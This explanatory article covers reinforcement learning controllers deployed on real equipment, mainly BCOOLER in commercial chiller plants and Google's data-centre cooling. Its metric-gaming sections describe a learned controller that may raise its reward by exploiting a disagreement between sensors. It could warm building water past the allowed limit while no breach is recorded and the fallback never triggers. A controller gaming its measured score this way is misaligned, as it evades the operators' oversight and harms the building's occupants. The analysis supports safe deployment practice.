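# Deployed reinforcement learning controllers that optimize real-world measurements

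## How a learned controller works, and what counts as deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total reward over time. Researchers developed most of the methods on games and simulated robots, where mistakes do no harm. Since the mid-2010s, a few groups have connected such programs to working equipment and live markets, using a measured quantity as the reward, such as the electricity a cooling plant uses, the comfort of people in an office, or the value an advertiser wins in auctions. Others have proposed the same for intensive care, with patients' survival as the reward.

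Each of these programs is a controller, which repeatedly reads measurements and chooses settings for a process. Most controllers, such as a household thermostat, involve no learning. In a learned controller, the rule comes from data and a score, and no one wrote it beforehand, so the engineers responsible for the equipment have to test the controller to find out what it does.

### One cooling plant, five minutes at a time

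A chiller plant makes the cold water that air-conditions a large building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller called BCOOLER, which the AI company DeepMind and its sister company Google ran on two such plants with the building-controls firm Trane. Chillers remove heat from the warm water returning from the building, and a second loop of water carries that heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors. Every part draws power, and using more in one part can save power in another. When the towers run harder, for example, they send colder water to the chillers, which then need less electricity. The balance that uses the least power changes with the weather, the demand for cooling and the number of machines running.

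Every five minutes, BCOOLER receives an observation of 50 temperature, flow and equipment-status readings, which the team chose from 176 available. It returns an action of twelve settings, including each chiller's target water temperature (between 40 and 52°F) and the number of towers to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a larger reward. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Trane's existing controller, the incumbent, also had a policy, which consisted of hand-written rules and used a constant target for the temperature of the water coming from the towers. BCOOLER usually set a lower target, and the plant as a whole used less power.

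A controller should consider more than the savings in the next five minutes, because its settings have effects that outlast that step. A new flow rate takes effect almost at once, but a limit on switching the chillers on and off meant that a chiller, once stopped, had to stay off for two hours. Reinforcement learning accounts for delayed effects with a value function, usually written Q(s, a), which is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy.

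BCOOLER uses ten neural networks, each of which estimates the plant's average power draw over the next 15 minutes from the current readings and a candidate action. For each past record, the training target is the average power the plant drew over the following 15 minutes. At every step, the program scores up to 100,000 candidate actions, discards those that break a limit or seem likely to lead to a breach, and usually sends the best of the rest. About one time in twenty, it explores instead, favouring actions that look promising and for which the networks' estimates differ. Fifteen minutes is too short a prediction period for deciding how many chillers to run, so the team used hand-written rules for that decision instead of the networks.

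### Learning from records and learning by acting

The networks need examples, and at first the only ones available are logged data, which are records of past situations, actions and results. The person or system that chose those actions is called the behaviour policy. Offline learning uses these records alone, without acting in the world. In online learning, the new policy acts, and training uses the results of its actions.

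Offline learning avoids putting the equipment at risk, but the records may lack the information needed to train a good controller. Luo and colleagues had almost a year of data from the incumbent controller, but its fixed rules had left many settings unchanged throughout, so the data could not show what changing them would do. Google had the same problem on the server floor of a data center. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) compared a controller trained on a week of ordinary records with one trained on three hours of deliberate random changes to fans and valves, kept within a safe range. The week of records contained 56 times as much data, but the controller trained on it cost about 7% more in power and water under comparable conditions.

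BCOOLER falls between the two methods. The team retrained it every day on all the data collected so far, including the roughly 300 new examples from each day of its own control. They eventually dropped the incumbent controller's records from training, although these were about ten times as plentiful as BCOOLER's own, so that the networks would learn how the condenser pumps affected energy use. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classifies BCOOLER as offline learning, which describes its first day better than later days, when its training data included the results of its own control.

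This kind of exploration is acceptable when the worst likely result is an hour of lukewarm water. No hospital would vary drug doses at random to improve a dataset, so existing records have to be used for both training and off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from logged data how well a different policy would have done.

### Setpoints, and the older controllers that carry them out

BCOOLER mostly sends setpoints, which are target values for lower-level equipment to reach, and does not move valves itself. When it sends a chiller a setpoint of 45°F, the chiller's own control loop runs the machine until its thermometer reads 45°F. Engineers call this supervisory control.

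*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a building's controls as a stack. PID controllers sit near the bottom. They are simple feedback loops that respond to an error's current size, accumulated history and rate of change. Above them, rules or a planning program choose the targets, called setpoints. Reinforcement learning can fit into this stack in four ways: it can tune the constants of an existing loop, replace the loop, share the work with a planning program, or generate the setpoints.

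The distinction also applies outside buildings. Meta's advertising system is a case of tuning, because the learner adjusts a couple of dozen numbers in a bidding formula the company already used, and only those numbers are deployed. Lazic and colleagues' server-floor controller worked at a lower level than BCOOLER. It replaced the local PID loops and set fan speeds and valve openings directly, every 30 seconds.

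A supervisory learner can do less damage. The building management system checks each of BCOOLER's actions and may alter it before passing it on, and the plant still works with the learner switched off. The drawback is that other software sits between an action and its result. During the trials, engineers made several changes to the program that translated BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands, so the same action did not necessarily have the same effect in autumn as in summer.

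### A ladder of deployment

Articles about learned controllers use "real-world" for anything from a calculation on old records to a system that has run for years. Six rungs separate the cases:

1. Past records. The policy never acts. Researchers estimate from logged data how it would have done.
2. Simulation. The policy acts on a program that imitates the process.
3. Silent running. The policy receives live measurements and computes actions that nobody carries out. BCOOLER began this way at each site, sending recommendations that the plant ignored until an operator flipped a switch.
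4. Advice. A person sees the recommendation and decides. Google's data centers worked like this from 2016, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, until operators complained that carrying out the advice took too much effort.
5. Closed-loop trial. Actions take effect without a person approving each one, for a limited period.
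6. Routine operation. The same, with no end date.

Systems can skip stages. The server-floor controller started with random exploration on the live floor, without needing a simulator or a period of giving advice first.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades robotic systems on a similar scale, from level 0 (simulation only) to level 5 (a commercial product), mainly by how varied the test conditions were. The six rungs used here are based on whether a person stands between the program's output and its effect, because that matters more for a chiller or a hospital patient. Tang and colleagues admit that their grading is partly subjective, because many papers describe a single real-world trial, and the placements below have the same weakness.

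| System | What it optimizes | Highest rung | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis | Patient survival | 1, past records | Learned from and scored on intensive-care records; Rawat finds no confirmed deployment in healthcare |
| Controllers for one office room and one office floor | Energy and comfort | 5, closed-loop trial | Luo and colleagues list both as exceptions in a field that mostly tests in simulation |
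| Google server floor | Temperature and air pressure near target, at low fan and water use | 5, closed-loop trial | About one day of control for each version tested |
| BCOOLER, two commercial sites | Plant energy | 5, closed-loop trial | Three months at each site |
| Google data-center cooling plants | Cooling energy | 6, routine operation | Company account of direct control at several sites; status as reinforcement learning disputed |
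| Alibaba search-ad bidding | Purchases won for the money spent | 6, routine operation | Rawat counts it as deployed; the published figures come from live tests |
| Meta ad bidding | Value of auctions won | 6, routine operation | Tuned formula in production, after two one-week live tests |

The policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is on the lowest rung and the two bidding systems are on the highest. The kind of decision each involves helps explain why. A bidding system makes millions of small decisions a day and gets the result of each one quickly, while a doctor treating sepsis makes a few large decisions, some of which can't be reversed.

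A system's level of deployment also affects how far to trust its reported gains. In Rawat's survey, gains range from tens of percent to more than 100% in simulations and historical backtests, but typically from a fraction of a percent to a few percent in tests against a live control. There are exceptions, including 13% at one of BCOOLER's sites and nearly 12% more revenue per room at a hotel chain. Part of the gap arises because simplified assumptions about occupancy or computing load inflate simulated results, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field. To accept a claim of production use, Rawat asks for documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its effect was measured. BCOOLER meets this standard, but many papers with "real-world" in the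 title report only a backtest.

### Is Google's cooling system reinforcement learning?

Rawat counts BCOOLER as a confirmed field trial of reinforcement learning but excludes the much larger system in Google's own data centers unless a public primary source shows that it was more than model predictive control. This older engineering method uses an explicit model of how the process evolves to search for the sequence of actions with the best forecast over a short horizon. It carries out the first action, then repeats the search with new measurements.

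Google's account partly supports Rawat. Gamble and Gao describe neural networks that predict how combinations of actions will affect future energy consumption, and a program that picks the combination with the lowest predicted consumption among those that meet the safety constraints. They never use the words "reinforcement learning". Lazic and colleagues, writing at Google in the same year, describe DeepMind's earlier work there as a predictive model of energy efficiency.

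DeepMind's researchers, however, have described Google's data-center cooling system as reinforcement learning. Dalal (2018), with co-authors at the company, lists data-center cooling among the industrial uses of reinforcement learning, but cites work from 2016, when the system only offered advice. Luo and colleagues go further, calling BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm "similar to" the one that controls cooling in Google's data centers and citing Gamble and Gao.

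Rawat asks for more than "similar to." Still, if BCOOLER qualifies, nothing in Gamble and Gao's description seems to disqualify its data-center predecessor. Both systems forecast energy use for a large set of candidate actions and take the best permitted one. The main technical difference is between these two and the server-floor controller, which used an explicit linear model of how each temperature and pressure changes from one 30-second step to the next to optimize a whole sequence of fan and valve settings. BCOOLER has no step-by-step model. Its networks predict the average outcome over the next 15 minutes directly from a single candidate action, and the estimate includes the effects of whatever actions usually followed. Its own choices also supply the next day's training data. That makes BCOOLER a rather shortsighted form of reinforcement learning, and its predecessor was probably the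 same.

Researchers use the term "reinforcement learning" more loosely than any such distinction would allow. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic and colleagues present their predictive controller as an application of reinforcement learning "in the wild". Of the three reviewers whose comments appear on the paper's NIPS page, two accepted that description and the third described the system as model predictive control.

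Rawat's rule is sensible for counting the successes of reinforcement learning but less useful for judging safety, because predictive and value-based controllers share a basic risk. Both search a large set of actions for the one with the best forecast, and this search tends to find actions whose forecasts are too optimistic.

### Four kinds of failure

Metric gaming means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the measurement's purpose. BCOOLER's reward covers only the chiller plant, so a policy that sent warmer water into the building could save energy at the plant while fans elsewhere ran harder to compensate, and the reward would rise. Luo and colleagues report no such case, but they do report that BCOOLER learned to work around two thermometers that disagreed. Supply water was to be no warmer than 45°F at the main pipe. A chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than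 the sensor there, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F. The team lists this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered. They are right if the main sensor was accurate, but if the chiller's sensor was, the building received warmer water than its managers had allowed.

Constraint violations are easier to spot because the limits are written down. Action constraints limit the settings themselves, and a program can enforce them with certainty by never sending a forbidden value. An outcome constraint limits a later measurement, such as the water temperature in 15 minutes, so the program can only predict whether it will hold. A fallback automatically returned control to the incumbent when BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance. Staff at DeepMind or Trane could also override BCOOLER by switching it off. Violations still need some interpretation, because the incumbent also broke the written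 limits at times, and some of those limits turned out to be tighter than they should have been.

Early versions of BCOOLER wrongly predicted what an action would do, a fault called model error. The incumbent controller had so rarely varied its settings that the networks learned to forecast energy use from weather and load alone. Their forecasts were accurate but useless for control, because they were much the same for every candidate action. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as going from two chillers to one at low load, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers and past data led them to expect. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and a model's combined score on them became the main test for releasing it.

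Networks that ignored the actions still did well on average prediction error, the usual measure, so the test missed the fault. This is a separate failure, misleading evaluation, in which a bad controller gets a good score. Some of the changes that fixed the networks made their prediction error worse, so a team that chose models by that measure alone could have kept the broken ones.

Off-policy evaluation, which uses logged data to estimate how other policies would perform, can fail even when the data come from a randomized experiment. Rawat simulated a shop whose customers come to expect the discounts they have recently seen, and used logged data to rank six pricing policies, the best of which was never to discount. When the log came from an experiment with every discount level equally likely, a standard evaluation method produced a ranking unrelated to the true one (a rank correlation of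 −0.04). A log of the same size from a mixture of seven past pricing policies raised the correlation to 0.70. Customers in the randomized experiment had grown used to moderate discounts, so the log contained very little data on how customers behave when they expect almost no discount. Under the no-discount policy, customers would have had such low expectations three-quarters of the time.

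## Limits on actions and limits on outcomes in cooling plants

A controller that saves energy in a cooling plant will keep operating close to its outcome constraints, such as a maximum of 45°F for the water sent to the building, because slightly warmer water takes less energy to produce. Its safety therefore depends on how well it forecasts a breach and how much margin it leaves for forecast errors.

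### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's first learned system for cooling only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes several groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the data center's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could check each recommendation against the operating limits.

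Jim Gao, one of the engineers, later described the pilot in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. The pilot covered a couple of data centers, where operators checked their email about every 15 minutes for new settings and entered them by hand. Some settings looked plainly wrong to Gao and the operators, but they tried them anyway, and energy use fell. Gao said the program stayed within the limits the staff already worked under, including how quickly a chiller could go on and off and how slowly a pump could run.

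Evans and Gao report that cooling used 40% less energy. Cooling is only part of the overhead that PUE measures, so this amounted to a 15% cut in that overhead. At a PUE of 1.09, the average Google gives for its data centers in 2025, a 15% cut would save a little over 1% of a site's electricity. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing, on which PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off. The timing makes it hard to attribute the drop to anything else, but a single day is a poor guide to the saving over a year.

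By August 2018, Google had let a successor set the equipment directly. The program had billions of possible actions at each step. According to Gamble and Gao, it estimated its confidence in each one and dropped those with low confidence. It also checked its chosen action against a list of safety limits from the data center's operators. The local control system then checked the instruction from the cloud against its own list, so a fault in the cloud software could not by itself push a setting out of range.

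Checking instructions in this way enforces only limits on actions. The local system can reject a setpoint that is out of range, but a setpoint within range may still overheat a room an hour later. Google guarded against that risk with the networks' forecasts, continuous monitoring and an automatic return to the older rules. It also limited the learned controller to a narrower operating range than the plants could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

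The energy saving was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) and compared the result with the plants' performance before the change. They credit the improvement to the additional data. Dividing by the cooling delivered corrects for changes in demand but not for the weather, and a plant needs less electricity per ton when the air outside is cold. One operator they quote was struck by how the system used winter conditions to make unusually cold water. Part of the improvement may therefore be seasonal, and a comparison with past records can't show how much.

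### Sorting 100,000 candidates every five minutes

Luo and colleagues explain how BCOOLER accounts for uncertain forecasts when it makes decisions, which Gamble and Gao do not explain for their program. BCOOLER uses a similar method on plants with several chillers and a less steady demand for cooling. With Trane and the plant managers, Luo and colleagues drew up 59 action constraints and 24 outcome constraints. Every five minutes, BCOOLER has about one minute to find values for its twelve settings that satisfy all the action constraints and will probably satisfy the outcome constraints.

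The program applies the action constraints first. Even with four possible values for each continuous setting, there are about ten million combinations. The program builds each combination one setting at a time and drops it as soon as it breaks an action constraint. This leaves about 100,000 combinations. If more remain, the program keeps a random sample of 100,000. It tries more values close to the current setting than far from it, so most candidates are small adjustments and a few are large changes.

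Next, each of the ten networks makes 25 forecasts for every candidate, one for the plant's average power and one for each outcome constraint. For an upper limit, it forecasts the highest reading in the next 15 minutes, and for a lower limit, the lowest. An average would hide short breaches. For example, water at 44°F for ten minutes and 47°F for five averages 45°F, which would satisfy a 45°F upper limit even though the water was two degrees too warm for a third of the time.

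The program then keeps only the candidates that pass this test:

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

Here *u* is the limit, *μ* is the mean of the ten forecasts, *σ* is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ, and *α* sets the size of the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used *α* = 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the forecasts for one candidate have a mean of 44.8°F. If their standard deviation is 0.1°F, the total is 44.9°F and the candidate passes. If it is 0.3°F, the total is 45.1°F and the candidate fails. BCOOLER can therefore run closer to a limit with settings that its data cover well than with unfamiliar ones.

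An alternative was to let the controller break a limit but subtract a penalty from its reward when it did. Setting the penalty requires a figure for how much energy a degree of excess warmth is worth. Luo and colleagues found such figures very hard to obtain, whereas their filter requires only the limit itself.

BCOOLER ranks the surviving candidates by forecast power use, adjusted for disagreement between the networks. Suppose candidate A has a forecast of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 30, and candidate B has a forecast of 510 kW with a standard deviation of 5. In 95% of steps, BCOOLER adds the standard deviation to the forecast and takes the lowest total, so it picks B (515) over A (530). In the other 5%, about 14 times in a full day, it explores by subtracting the standard deviation and choosing at random, with better odds for lower totals. A (470) is then more likely to be chosen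 than B (505). If A does use less power, the next day's networks will have learned this. Exploratory actions come from the same filtered list, so they also have to pass the test for every outcome constraint.

The margin has two weaknesses. First, the ten networks have the same design and learn from the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Their spread shows how firmly the data determine a forecast, but if the data are wrong, for instance because a thermometer is badly calibrated, all ten can make similar errors. Second, one standard deviation is a small margin. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six. Doubling the margin would reduce that to about one in forty, but it would also rule out many of the actions that save the most energy.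 Luo and colleagues accepted some breaches. They describe BCOOLER as satisfying the outcome constraints if its forecasts are correct, with manual adjustments where needed.

### A trial on alternating days

The two test sites were a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's existing controller alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues left out data from the first two hours after each handover so that conditions left by one controller would not affect the other's results.

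Alternating between the controllers gives them similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. To correct for the remaining mismatch, the team grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

In an invented example, a cooling plant draws 300 kW under the incumbent controller and 255 kW under the learned one in mild, quiet hours, a saving of 15%. In hot, busy hours it draws 600 kW and 570 kW, a saving of 5%. If 60% of the hours are mild, the saving averages 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11% across all hours. An engineer who measured the incumbent in a hot August and the learned controller in a mild October would compare 600 kW with 255 kW and report a saving of 57.5%, most of which came from the weather.

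While preparing the two plants for BCOOLER, engineers improved the existing controller by tuning its rules. A before-and-after comparison would also have credited BCOOLER with the gains from that work. The alternating trial compared BCOOLER with the tuned controller, and BCOOLER still used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues reasonably infer that the saving over an average plant would be larger.

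The design helps evaluate safety as well as energy use. Both controllers sometimes violated outcome constraints, at comparable rates. Without the incumbent's days for comparison, every violation would have looked like the learned controller's fault.

Savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, and smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that a plant near full capacity leaves the controller few choices, since almost all the equipment has to run hard. They expect the results to hold across the year because the trials covered a range of weather as the seasons changed. A plant in a hot climate, or one that is usually close to capacity, would probably save less.

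The measured saving also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the networks had more data, engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. Matching hours by weather doesn't rule out the weather explanation, because the overall figure still rises when more of the hours fall into groups where BCOOLER does well. The rise in Google's saving from 12% to 30% has the same possible explanations and a weaker baseline, so it is poor evidence that such systems improve simply by running for longer.

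Alternating controllers daily can't detect slow damage. If BCOOLER's settings wore out a pump faster, the incumbent would use the same worn pump the next morning, so the two controllers would still look alike. Detecting such damage would require comparing separate plants or following one plant for years.

### Limits that conflicted, and limits nobody had written down

A plant manager can tell at once when something is wrong, but listing every unacceptable situation in advance is much harder. The managers at BCOOLER's sites had never needed such a list, because the incumbent controller's rules specified what to do in each case. The team had to write one for BCOOLER, in a form precise enough for a program.

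Some of the limits were complicated. In one, the maximum permitted value of a temperature depended on six other quantities, some of them live measurements and others values that the manager had chosen and might change. The team also found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. A program can enforce an action constraint with certainty only as it is written, so a mismatch in units can make it enforce the wrong limit.

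During some steps, BCOOLER produced no action, which the team traced to conflicting constraints. Suppose one rule requires 3,000 gallons of water a minute whenever two chillers run, another limits a single pump to 2,500, and a third forbids restarting a pump within half an hour of stopping it. Each rule is sensible, but if the plant needs a second chiller ten minutes after a pump has stopped, no combination of settings satisfies all three. BCOOLER then handed control back to the incumbent, so the conflict reduced the savings but did not harm the building. The engineers worked out with Trane which constraints were necessary and changed the others.

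Other limits were too strict, even though they always left some actions available. The team found these by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the incumbent's. Several times, the incumbent had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the constraint. This was reasonable because the plant had already run with those settings, but an action that is safe when the incumbent uses it may not be safe whenever a learned controller might choose it.

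In most of the faults that Luo and colleagues list, BCOOLER had too little freedom. That may be because such faults are easier to find. Constraints that can't all be satisfied stop the program, and overly strict ones become apparent when BCOOLER's choices are compared with the incumbent's. A missing constraint produces no error. The controller uses the extra freedom, and the omission is discovered when a person looks at the plant and objects. DeepMind and Trane staff could switch BCOOLER off when its recommendations made them uncomfortable, which partly substituted for the limits nobody had thought to write down.

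### Checking that a network has learned what the settings do

The filter depends on the accuracy of its forecasts, and BCOOLER's early networks would have made it useless because they ignored the settings. For an outcome constraint, such a network gives every candidate the same forecast, so the filter either passes them all or rejects them all. The safety margin may not help, since ten networks can all ignore the settings and still agree closely.

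Luo and colleagues exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time. They called these checks unit tests, after the tests programmers run on individual pieces of software.

For each one, the team first had to establish the right answer. Cooling engineers said, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To measure how much, the team plotted the chillers' total power against the building's load, using records from hours with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A network that had learned only that more chillers use more power would therefore be wrong at the higher load.

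When the team edited a record from a period of low load to show one chiller instead of two, the early networks' forecast of energy use did not change. Another test raised and lowered a chiller setpoint by half a degree from 42°F.

Eventually the team had too many tests to inspect by eye, so they combined the results into one score and used it to decide which models to release. For each relationship, they took the difference between the predicted and expected change, divided it by a typical change for that relationship, and averaged over many records. They then averaged across the relationships. A lower score is better. For example, if engineers expect a warmer setpoint to save 4 kW, a network predicts 3 kW, and a typical change is 4 kW, the 1 kW error becomes 0.25. If the network's prediction doesn't change with the setpoint, the result is 1.

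The team also used the tests to guide the repair. It stopped giving every forecast every input. For example, the forecast of water flow received only the flow setpoint and a few readings from around the pump, which left the network fewer ways to predict flow from the weather. Forecasts that needed different inputs got separate branches of the network. After these changes, the forecasts matched the expected changes much more closely.

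*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that researchers rarely relate a model's accuracy to the energy it saves, and that they report a good forecast of computing load as a result in itself. Accuracy and energy savings can be only weakly related, as they were for BCOOLER's early networks.

One limitation of the unit tests is that they reward agreement with what engineers already believe. In Gao's account of the Google pilot, the operators thought the program had learned the wrong thing and then watched energy use fall, which suggests that engineers shouldn't rely too heavily on their expectations. BCOOLER's tests still leave the search free to find surprising combinations, such as running the cooling towers harder to spare the chillers, because they concern one setting at a time, where physics and experience are fairly reliable. However, a few dozen relationships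 can't cover every combination of twelve settings, and the trials were too short for the team to measure how much the tests, or any other single change, contributed to the savings.

### Learned cooling since BCOOLER

Companies have since reported several more learned controllers for data centers and are planning others. NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. The best-known reported saving is still Google's 40% from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data-center operators, warns that reported double-digit savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in estimating their own.

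The newer systems also differ in how they handle limits. The data-center company Equinix uses a learned controller that makes small changes to air temperature and humidity. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a gateway that sits between the controller and the equipment and blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside safe operation. The gateway resembles Google's local check, but it also reports each rejection to the controller as something to avoid. The controller should then make fewer unsafe recommendations, and the gateway still blocks any that it makes.

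Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that sets how much air the fans supply and has run in one region since 2021. Meta considered learning on live equipment too risky, so it trained the policy in a physics-based simulation of the building, starting from real past conditions. The controller was meant to use less energy and water while either keeping the temperature rise in front of the servers below a threshold or keeping the air pressure there high enough to stop hot exhaust from flowing back. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range in the pilot, and by 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centers.

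Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the temperature limit into the reward as a penalty, which BCOOLER's designers had avoided. Their policy learned entirely from past records and then set fan speeds and water valves in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China for more than 2,000 hours in total. The penalty for each temperature sensor is ln(1 + e^(*T* − *ρ*)), where *T* is the reading and *ρ* the threshold. It is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. Because the penalty rises smoothly, it discourages temperatures close to the limit as well as above it. The designers multiply it by a weight they choose. If the weight is too small, a policy could break the limit and still earn a higher reward by saving energy.

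Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limit in the commercial rooms. The operator had let them control only four of the eleven cooling units in a room at first, then six, and all of them once the results were good. They compared methods more freely on a small test installation of 22 servers, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Two other learning methods used little energy but let the air in front of the servers exceed the limit, so they would have looked successful if judged on energy use alone.

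The savings from these systems measure different things against different baselines:

| System | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one region | 20% less energy for supply fans and 4% less water | The earlier rules for airflow |
| Zhan and colleagues, two server rooms | 14–21% less energy for air-cooling units, relative to the servers' energy | Selected periods under PID control with similar server load |
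| Benitez, Equinix site in Frankfurt | 900 MWh less a year | No stated baseline |
| Benitez, Equinix site in Singapore | 10% annual improvement in PUE | No stated baseline |

Zhan and colleagues' largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing a few days under the learned controller in late October and November with two days under PID control in May. Server load was similar in these periods, but the season and the temperature of the incoming water may have differed. A fairer comparison uses two consecutive fortnights in June and July, one under each controller. The learned controller used less energy at every level of load in that comparison.

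Their measure also omits the electricity that the chillers use to make cold water. It counts only the electricity of the air-cooling units, which is mostly for fans. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 7% slower cuts its power by about 20%. Zhan and colleagues expected the extra electricity needed for cold water to be marginal and included a penalty for valve opening in the reward, but the 14–21% saving does not subtract that electricity. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW, so even a modest increase in the chillers' power would matter.

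Equinix's figures are even harder to interpret, because the company has spent $36 million on more efficient equipment at 79 sites and Benitez does not separate the effect of learned control from the effects of other improvements.

Phaidra, the company that Gao co-founded after leaving Google, has built a learned controller for the liquid that cools AI chips, whose power draw can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), a PID controller responds only after the liquid warms up, three to five minutes late, while the learned controller monitors the chips' power and acts within ten seconds. In live tests against well-tuned PID controllers, including tests at the cloud company CoreWeave, it made temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, though they come from a direct comparison. The smaller overshoots have yet to produce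 energy savings. Operators currently keep the liquid colder than necessary as a buffer against temperature spikes, and with smaller spikes they could save energy by running it warmer.

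## When the meter reading and the thing measured differ

A controller works with meter readings, and software calculates its reward and outcome constraints from them. A better reading usually means the plant is running better, but in metric gaming the score improves while the plant runs no better.

Several other events can look like gaming. A surprising optimization achieves a real gain by an unexpected method. For example, BCOOLER often made the condenser water colder than the existing controller did, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers. A sensor error can occur under any controller, and it plays a part in gaming only if it improves the controller's score. A plain constraint violation breaks a written limit, but it appears in the plant's records and so misleads nobody.

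A practical test is whether the people who chose the metric would still approve if they saw how the controller improved it. A plant manager would have no reason to object if the condenser water was colder and the total on the power meter was lower, but would object if the controller cut the plant's power use only by moving the work to fans elsewhere in the building.

When people object to a controller's result, the gain may still be real but have an unwanted side effect that nobody thought to forbid. The fault is then a missing constraint rather than gaming. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning. In some cases the score was flawed and researchers had to change it, while in others the score was reasonable but they had to add a limit they had left unstated. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary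 between these cases fuzzy, because the score and the limits together define the task.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a more mechanical check. An engineer takes a run that contains the suspect behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the scores. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. However, the check only works if someone has already decided that the behaviour is undesirable. For example, a warmer chiller setpoint usually saves energy at the plant and so raises BCOOLER's score, whether or not the building can tolerate the warmer water.

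### A chiller set to 47°F

The approval test is harder to apply to the mismatch between BCOOLER's two temperature sensors. The 45°F limit applied to the master sensor on the main supply pipe, but the chiller's control loop used its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. A setpoint of 45°F therefore gave a master reading of 43°F. BCOOLER chose 47°F, which raised the master reading to the limit and saved energy.

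BCOOLER did not need to identify a faulty sensor to do this. Its networks could learn from past records that the master reading ran two degrees below the setpoint. The table compares what happens if each sensor was the accurate one:

| | Master sensor right, chiller's sensor 2°F too high | Chiller's sensor right, master sensor 2°F too low |
|---|---|---|
| True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | 43°F, colder than necessary | 45°F, at the limit |
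| True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint | 45°F, at the limit | 47°F, two degrees too warm |
| Master reading at a 47°F setpoint | 45°F | 45°F |
| Effect of BCOOLER's choice | Corrects a wasteful error | Breaks the limit with no breach on record |

BCOOLER's action, the readings and the reward are the same in both columns, but a manager who knew the true temperature would approve in one case and object in the other.

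Luo and colleagues have some evidence for treating the case as a correction. They plotted the two readings against each other for periods when only one chiller was running and the sensors should have agreed. The readings differed, and the relationship between them changed abruptly when technicians calibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those sensors had been at fault in that example. Luo and colleagues add that even accurate sensors may differ because they measure the water at slightly different places. That probably doesn't explain a master reading two degrees colder, since chilled water tends to warm up along a pipe. Still, comparing two thermometers shows only that they disagree, and finding the faulty one requires a third, accurate thermometer in the same water.

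Drift in the master sensor matters more under a controller like BCOOLER than under fixed rules. If the rules always set the chiller to 45°F, a master sensor that gradually reads lower affects only the logged temperature. BCOOLER would respond to the same drift by making the water gradually warmer, which would reduce energy use. A trial on alternating days would count that as a saving, and the automatic fallback would not trigger because no breach would be recorded. If the sensor gradually read higher instead, BCOOLER would make the water too cold and save less energy, so engineers would have more reason to investigate.

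Repairing a sensor can also cause a breach. Suppose the chiller's sensor was at fault and a technician corrects it. A setpoint of 47°F now produces water at 47°F, but networks trained on the old records may still predict 45°F. BCOOLER gathers new examples slowly, so the error could last a while. The master sensor would at least show this breach, and the fallback would respond if the breach exceeded the tolerance.

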